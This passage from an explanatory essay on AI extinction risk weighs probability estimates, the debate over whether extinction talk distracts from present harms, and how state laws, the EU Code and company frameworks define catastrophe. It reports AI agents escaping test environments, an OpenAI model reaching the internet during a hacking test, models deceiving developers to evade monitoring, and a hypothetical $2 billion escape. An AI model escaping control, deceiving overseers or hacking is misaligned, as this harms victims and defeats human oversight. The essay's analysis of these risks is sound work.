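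The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to unprecedented events. Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical objection, using two hypothetical forecasters who each predict a mixture of likely and unlikely events. Both know the true probabilities, but the first reports them exactly, while the second never gives a number below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million predictions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, because the second one's mistakes are rare and barely affect the score.

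This is less damaging than it looks, because testers could ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen. If none does, the forecaster is almost certainly exaggerating, since accurate forecasts would produce that result with a probability of only 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Such a test can detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks. But passing it wouldn't show that a forecaster had any insight into AI, so it doesn't answer the objection about unprecedented events.

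Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. They mention reasons the estimates might be too low but find them less persuasive.

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events are useful for policy. Grace argues that every decision to rush or restrain a technology is a bet on its benefits and harms, whether or not anybody writes down the odds. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would certainly prevent a $10 trillion disaster. A government that considers only the money and refuses to pay is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 0.1%.

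The reply is correct, but it shows only that a decision implies a limit on the probability. The refusal is consistent with a probability of 0.09% or of one in a billion. A government might also refuse because it doubts that the safeguard would work, not because it thinks the probability is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty doesn't also weaken the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

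Englander is right that the missing evidence undermines a confident 0.001% as much as a confident 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that a democratic government owes people an explanation before it restricts what they can do. An expert's gut feeling of 10% is a poor explanation, but the public can examine an argument about what AI agents can do and how they behave.

Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts can start from a decision and work out how likely a disaster would need to be to change it, instead of asking how likely a disaster is.

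### A 50% chance of 100 million deaths

Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people and leaves everyone else alive. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 50 million expected deaths. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the chance of extinction that gives the same result is:

*50 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.6%*

By this measure, a 0.6% chance that everyone dies is as bad as an even chance of a disaster deadlier than the Second World War. Showing that extinction is unlikely therefore isn't enough to show that it matters less. It has to be less likely than about 1 in 166. Here is what some of the estimates in this section would mean for the comparison:

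| Chance of extinction | Whose figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 million | College graduates, answering "1 in X" | About 550 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, for AI | 32 million |
| 0.6% | The break-even point | 50 million |
| 3% | Median AI expert in the tournament | 249 million |
| 5% | College graduates, answering in percentages | 415 million |
| 10% | The lower limit of Hubinger's estimate | 830 million |

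The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the time limits vary and the college graduates were estimating extinction from any cause. But the estimates differ far too widely for that to matter much. The survivable disaster is worse if the superforecasters are right, while extinction is about five times worse if the AI experts are right. For the college graduates, the answer depends on the question's wording.

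Counting future generations would put extinction first on almost any estimate of its probability, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty. With Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, even a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of more than 600 million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God.

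A government with a limited budget also needs to know how much each precaution would help. Reducing the chance of the survivable disaster from 50% to 40% would save an expected 10 million lives, while reducing the chance of extinction from 0.6% to 0.5% would save 8.3 million. Nobody can measure a change that small in the risk of extinction. Some precautions, such as better containment for agents that can hack, could plausibly reduce both risks, and a government could adopt those without first deciding which risk is greater.

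## Whether talk of extinction hides other harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do damage, however likely extinction is. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make this case in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that already exist: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They write that these are the real threat from AI, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

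People who call extinction talk a distraction may be making any of these four claims:

- It makes the public worry less about harm that AI is already doing.
- It diverts money and legislation from that harm.
- It makes AI companies look powerful and lets them decide what the debate is about.
- It hides outcomes that would be terrible but would leave people alive.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Companies might profit from frightening people, for instance, without anyone becoming less worried about deepfakes.

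### Do people stop worrying about other harms?

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote. But he repeats the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that such claims can create a "convenient smokescreen" for present dangers such as fraud and deepfakes, even if nobody intends it.

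If talk of extinction distracts the public from other harms, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

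One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

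Here is how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
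| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at that threshold you would expect three or four to pass by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

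If extinction talk distracted people, the seven results for immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though most of those are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the largest change in the table. It didn't reappear in June, when there were more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The May result was probably a fluke, but it makes the evidence mixed rather than a clean refutation.

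In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if taken literally, since few harms are as large as the end of humanity. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything serious.

### What five headlines can't show

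The participants read a handful of headlines once. Someone who sees warnings of extinction in the news every week for a year might react differently. By 2024, the control group had also lived through the publicity around the 2023 statement. If that publicity had made everyone a little less concerned about bias, the experiments couldn't have detected it.

Worry also differs from attention, which is limited. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but nobody can read every article, and a front page has room for only one main story. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes or sign a petition, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

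The experiments are even weaker evidence about institutions. A legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose which dangers to address, even if its members are equally worried about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, accepts that the results count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding, regulators' attention or the choice of experts. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

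### Which warnings persuade people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of test, measuring which warnings about AI people find compelling. The study, run in October 2025, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 American participants saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

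This counts against the claim that extinction talk crowds out other concerns, because people who find a message about their jobs more compelling are unlikely to forget about their jobs when they hear about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that very few people had been searching Google for "AI extinction", despite the publicity since 2023. But this was 11 months before Coxon's post, and things may have changed since.

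The test ranks messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade people. It didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for campaigning organisations, wanted to know how to mobilise the public, not whether a warning is accurate.

The company leaders' warnings may be less persuasive than their critics fear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to a script about AI risk. In late July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe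 stopped seeming like scaremongering.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are small, so the break-in may not explain the whole difference. The result is plausible, though, because people can judge an incident for themselves but mostly have to take an executive's warning on trust. In the July groups, people supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

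Other studies have changed the wording or tone of messages about AI, but not in the way that would settle the argument over "extinction":

- In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk raised people's estimates of the danger the most, while hopeful ones did more to increase support for regulation.
- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating it.
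- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 84% wanted Congress to make sure somebody addressed the risk of losing control of AI. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it.

The last of these is a poll by an advocacy group, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. When voters hear "losing control of AI", they may be thinking of the companies, employers and governments that use it.

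None of these studies compares the beliefs, trust and support for regulation of people warned about extinction with those of people given the same warning about loss of control. Such experiments seem to be rare or missing, although they would be cheap to run. Researchers could change only the outcome described in an article, then question readers again a month later to see whether the effect lasted.

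### Money and laws

Hanna and Bender worry especially about the effect on regulators. They think companies' research reports misdirect officials towards "imaginary scenarios", and they complain that in 2023 AI executives made toothless voluntary promises to the White House that hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers. The paper itself argues that the fear of extinction attracts investment to rich countries' technology while people elsewhere bear the burden, and that the usual lists of immediate harms don't describe the global South's problems well either.

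Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such diversion has happened. They rely partly on an observational study from late 2023 that used five kinds of evidence to examine what happened to other causes after talk of extinction became prominent that spring.

The study began with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is reasonable, but the summit's time was limited and most of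 it went to extreme risks.

Funding for groups that work on present harms did not fall. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this money before the publicity. Funding for work on present harms could also have grown while shrinking as a share of all spending on AI's risks.

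The study then estimated how Google searches for existential risk affected searches for 14 related topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, it couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and to reduce searches for "copyright" and, very slightly, "AI ethics". The study adjusted for general interest in AI, which could increase both kinds of search, but it assumed that the searches had no other common causes, which is unlikely. Also, most people who search for "copyright" aren't thinking about AI.

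Well-known critics of the focus on extinction gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the publicity as before it, and some, including Bender, saw a jump. This shows that the debate brought them an audience, though their new followers may not have wanted to hear about harms such as wage theft.

The last comparison was with environmentalism, where climate change gets far more attention than air pollution, although air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. That share has still fallen over the past three decades. It might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether attention to one danger leads people to neglect another.

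Only the search estimates tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from the general growth of interest in AI that year. The rest of the evidence suggests that work on present harms continued, and often grew, but nobody knows how much it would have grown without the talk of extinction. The study also covers only a few months after the publicity began, and its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about existential risk. Still, funding for work on present harms did not collapse in 2023, and lawmakers did not forget about deepfakes.

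### Is the distraction argument sound?

Swoboda and colleagues also set out the distraction argument step by step. The first step lists four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, policy debates that technology executives dominate, public discussion that companies steer towards the future, and laws about future AI instead of current AI. The next step is that these effects, if they exist, distract from real harm.

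For each supposed effect of extinction talk, you can ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems. Investment passes only the first test. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in the year after ChatGPT's release. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the fear of extinction than that the fear led to the investment. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they are also prominent in those of most other industries, so extinction talk may not be the cause.

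They point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is a good counterexample to the idea that lawmakers focused only on extinction. But it covers only one governor in one year, and it doesn't show how much time the legislature had spent on the vetoed bill.

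Their last objection is that attention isn't always a fixed quantity, so concern about one AI danger can spread to others. They admit that some trade-offs are real. A company that spends its safety budget on removing bigoted text from its training data helps with a current problem but may do nothing to stop a superintelligence from seizing power. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which seems fair as long as that isn't taken to mean it has been disproved. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the 2023 pause.

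The word "distraction" is also a problem because it implies that attention has moved to something less important. If a restaurant is on fire, the alarm takes the diners' attention away from their food, but nobody would call it a distraction. Whether extinction talk is a distraction therefore depends partly on how likely extinction is, which better data on headlines and grants won't settle. People who disagree about how likely extinction is usually also disagree about whether talking about it is a distraction.

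A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price objects in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that such arguments overlook the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A danger shouldn't be dismissed for being hypothetical, since every accident that safety engineers prevent stays hypothetical. The principle gives people a reason to investigate the risk of extinction, but not to talk about it more than anything else.

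### Does it help the companies?

Warnings about extinction may be good for business even if they don't take attention from other problems. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. AI that powerful would also seem able to handle ordinary tasks such as answering emails. He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone means them to be.

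The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, where he argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors give them billions more each time someone predicts extinction. This is possible, but Marcus doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of improvements in the companies' products.

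Talk of extinction would be an unusual way to sell AI. Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the dangers of their products. Serazio could answer that AI is different, because an AI that can outwit humanity must be very clever, while causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette any better. But his own research complicates the theory. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Companies apparently prefer to talk to customers about things like book clubs and fan letters. Talk of extinction may work better on investors than on customers, because investors want to own something powerful.

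In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls AI companies' behaviour "doom trolling". He compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their products could destroy the economy or the human species, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

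AI companies usually defend their work by saying that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it first. This defence isn't absurd, because a superintelligence built by a rival could kill everybody. Ford couldn't say the same about trucks, because a fire in a rival's truck doesn't burn Ford's customers. But the defence is extremely convenient for the companies, and even the least careful one in the race can use it. It also doesn't justify speeding up the race.

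By September, Newport was less inclined to suspect the companies of cynicism. He wrote that the more he talked to people connected with them, the more he believed that a real commitment to futurist ideas was behind their irresponsible behaviour.

We can't tell from either motive whether AI could kill everyone. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Serazio accepts this, writing that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". But a profit motive does make the warning weaker evidence of what the speaker believes.

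Suppose you think it is as likely as not that an executive privately fears extinction. If he did, there would be an 80% chance that he would say so in public. If he didn't, there would still be a 60% chance, because it helps to sell shares. Hearing the warning should then raise your estimate only from 50% to 57%:

*0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57*

If speaking out would end his career, he might do it with a probability of 40% when he is afraid and 5% when he isn't. The same warning should then raise your estimate to 89%, which is why a resignation is more convincing than a press release. But this is only the probability that he is afraid, and you have to look at his reasons to find out whether he is right to be.

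### Who sets the terms?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that critics who debate probabilities have already conceded too much. He thinks the industry has persuaded people that the builders of AI are the best judges of its effects on the world, when their expertise is much narrower. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage of AI.

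He has a point about expertise, since training language models doesn't teach people about viruses or how governments react in a crisis. But people outside the industry are also part of the debate. Many signatories of the 2023 statement had no stake in an AI company, and Hinton left Google to speak more freely. The same doubt applies to reassuring forecasts from people who build AI.

Ball's earlier article objects more specifically to the language used about AI. News reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as if it were a serial killer, and Amodei wrote about agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, describes the same event in terms of what people did. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and its staff could have stopped the model at any time if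 they had been paying attention.

Mitchell's description is better because it shows the company what to fix. But the fault Ball identifies is in the word "rogue", not "extinction". Coxon warned about extinction and still blamed people, accusing two named companies of gambling with everyone's lives. And someone can describe a small accident, such as a deleted database, without mentioning the people involved.

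### What happens to the outcomes in between?

Extinction is so extreme that anything less can sound like good news. A viewer who hears an expert explain that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 may conclude that there is little to worry about. Marcus, who gave almost exactly that reassurance, wrote in the same article that AI was already causing harm and posed many real risks, but those warnings are easy to miss beneath his headline. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* points out that AI could be catastrophic in many ways "whether or not it will bring about our extinction", and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future.

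Some outcomes short of extinction are easy to picture, such as a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Others are harder to picture, especially gradual disempowerment. It would involve no sudden event that made the news, and a public expecting killer robots might not recognise it.

Newport makes a related argument about agents that can hack. He doesn't think they will become superintelligent, but he writes that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". He suspects that AI companies lose sight of this. Someone who believes that the fate of humanity depends on winning a race may care less about the damage done along the way, and he thinks this is how OpenAI came to run such a careless hacking test. He acknowledges that the cause could also have been commercial pressure, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and a high score would have helped. If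 he is right about the motive, the fear of extinction contributed to a smaller but real harm inside a company, where a survey of the public wouldn't detect that effect.

There is little direct evidence on whether extinction talk hides these outcomes from the public. Hoes and Gilardi sorted harms into existential and immediate ones, with no separate category for a huge disaster that humanity survives. Polls suggest that people can worry about extinction and these outcomes at the same time. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60% of people in various surveys said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and this share had held steady through more than two years of warnings about extinction.

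### When milder words mislead

Coxon made the opposite accusation. In the post that Marcus reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their fear. Coxon is only one witness, but Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people inside Anthropic were more frightened than its customers might have guessed.

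A milder word can be accurate and still mislead. A researcher might think there is an 8% chance that AI kills everyone and a 2% chance that it does serious damage that people survive. She could truthfully tell a journalist that she sees a 10% risk of "severe disruption to society", but most readers would think of a recession or a long power cut. "Loss of control" can mislead in a similar way, because some official definitions are broad enough to include an unwanted purchase of eggs. If the researcher means that everyone could die, "extinction" is the clearest word.

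Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously, but advise campaigners who want stronger rules to begin with jobs, children and mental health rather than extinction. They hope that rules introduced over concerns about chatbots and suicide, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, will later help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might stop at parental controls and content warnings. Those could protect some children, but they wouldn't keep an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment. A lawmaker who had heard only about children would have no reason to think the rules were missing anything.

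## How laws and company policies define the danger

The word "extinction" doesn't appear in California's or New York's law on AI catastrophes, or in the European Union's list of the main risks that AI developers should assess. Lawmakers chose smaller outcomes that are easier to verify, such as $1 billion in damage. Anything that killed everyone would pass those thresholds, so the laws cover extinction too, but many of their requirements, such as filing reports, are better suited to disasters that people survive.

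### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that train an AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

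- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines the danger in almost the same words as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026 to align the two laws, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT. Both laws may face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

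The definition leaves out several dangers that people worry about. Because the harm must come from a single incident, Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk doesn't count, however much damage the smaller harms do together. A peaceful takeover doesn't count either. An AI that ended up running the country would have evaded its developer's control, but the definition also requires deaths, injuries or lost property.

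The word "foreseeable" could also exclude failures that nobody designed or predicted. But a court might decide, as with negligence, that a failure was foreseeable if the developer knew that agents sometimes escape from tests.

California and New York require companies to report any "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk. Loss of control counts by itself only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

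Both laws also bear on Coxon's complaint that AI executives sound calmer in public than they feel. They bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. A company that knew its model could help terrorists make a virus couldn't call it harmless. But Coxon was mostly worried about systems nobody has built yet, and an executive who plays down their dangers probably isn't breaking the law. SB 53's new whistleblower protections wouldn't have helped Coxon much either, because they cover employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and he worked on pretraining.

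### Rules without a minimum death toll

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, lists four systemic risks that every company following it must assess: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the four has a minimum number of deaths. Companies must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society, such as concentration of power and damage to democratic processes. These examples are closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in the state laws.

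Unlike the state definitions, the Code also considers whether harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which is one of the features that can make a risk systemic. But the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the EU's AI Act.

On the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill defines loss of control almost entirely by what the AI does. A system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended is in a "loss-of-control scenario" even if it does no damage, so the agent that bought unwanted eggs would qualify. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and help Congress judge whether they could pose "existential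 threats to humanity". It doesn't mention extinction, and the same tests would cover threats to civil liberties and jobs.

### What triggers a company's safeguards

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for harm than the states do. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm has "High" capability and needs safeguards before release. A model that could open up new routes to severe harm has "Critical" capability and needs safeguards during development as well.

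OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out hacking capabilities at the Critical level, the top of its scale, in Astra, a model it was still preparing for release. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Reaching the Critical level can therefore lead to extra safeguards without delaying a model for long.

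OpenAI's rules on loss of control are less definite. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it listed a model's ability to copy itself, act alone for long periods or undermine safeguards as subjects for research, because it was still working out how these could cause severe harm and how to test for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. For example, an accident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under California law but fall far short of what OpenAI calls "severe harm".

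Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating "catastrophic risks". The first version, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of such risks, and matched safeguards to a model's capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced the roadmap and risk reports, welcomed the transparency but noted that both depend largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company wouldn't keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

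Google DeepMind also defines the danger by capabilities. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. That version also extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

The heads of all three companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a bar of thousands of deaths may look oddly low. But a safeguard that started working only when everyone was about to die would be useless, and a model that could kill everyone would presumably be able to kill thousands first. The thresholds are also tiny by the standards of the literature on global catastrophes:

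| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, "global catastrophe" | About 830 million dead, or a comparable impact | No figure |

The numbers of deaths in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 16 million. A company can truthfully tell a regulator that it has assessed "catastrophic risk" without having considered anything a philosopher would call a global catastrophe.

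### A $2 billion escape

Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment, hacks into other companies and does $2 billion of damage to their systems. Nobody gets hurt, and engineers stop the agent after a week. The developer is large enough for both state laws to apply, and it follows the EU Code.

| Rules | Does the escape count? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, because the damage is above $1 billion | Report within 15 days |
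| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for the same reason | Report within 72 hours |
| EU Code | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Report within five days, or two if it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is unacceptable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, and it would count with no damage at all | Take part in government testing and hand over code, data and weights on request, but not report the incident |
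| OpenAI's framework | Not as "severe harm" | Add safeguards if the escape shows High or Critical capability |

The deadlines fall at different times. If the developer learns on day 1 that its model is involved, and on day 5 that the damage has passed $1 billion, the European report is due on day 6, while the agent is still loose. New York's is due on day 8, a day after the engineers stop the agent, and California's on day 20. The state reports would help officials prepare for the next escape but might come too late to help with this one.

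Neither state counts a fall in share prices as property damage, so the $2 billion figure also needs checking. If $1.2 billion of the loss came from investors selling the victims' shares, only $800 million would remain, and the escape would no longer qualify as a catastrophe. It wouldn't qualify as a loss of control either, because nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report it only if the agent had used deception in the way the laws describe. By the same reasoning, although the Hugging Face break-in was one of the clearest warnings so far, OpenAI might not have had to report it under either law.

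Both laws fine developers for failures such as missing a deadline or breaking the safety framework that large developers must publish, but neither makes the developer pay for the damage. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the damage in this case. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that had promised in its framework to seal off its tests could face a fine for leaving a way out, even if it reported the escape on time. New York's act gives the victims no new right to sue, so they would have to rely on ordinary law, including negligence.

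Under OpenAI's framework, the size of the loss matters less than what it shows about the agent's abilities. An agent that can escape and do $2 billion of damage is very good at hacking, and would probably need stronger safeguards even if it had been caught before it did any damage. Google DeepMind's capability levels lead to a similar result. Anthropic would presumably describe the escape in a risk report.

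Two House bills from July 2026 would fill some of the gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) would treat losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a second bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model and would require companies to build the means to do so in advance. Only the second bill, of all these measures, would have let the government intervene directly during the week when the agent was loose.

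### Bans, reports and limits

People who fear extinction tend to favour a ban or a pause, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, also proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

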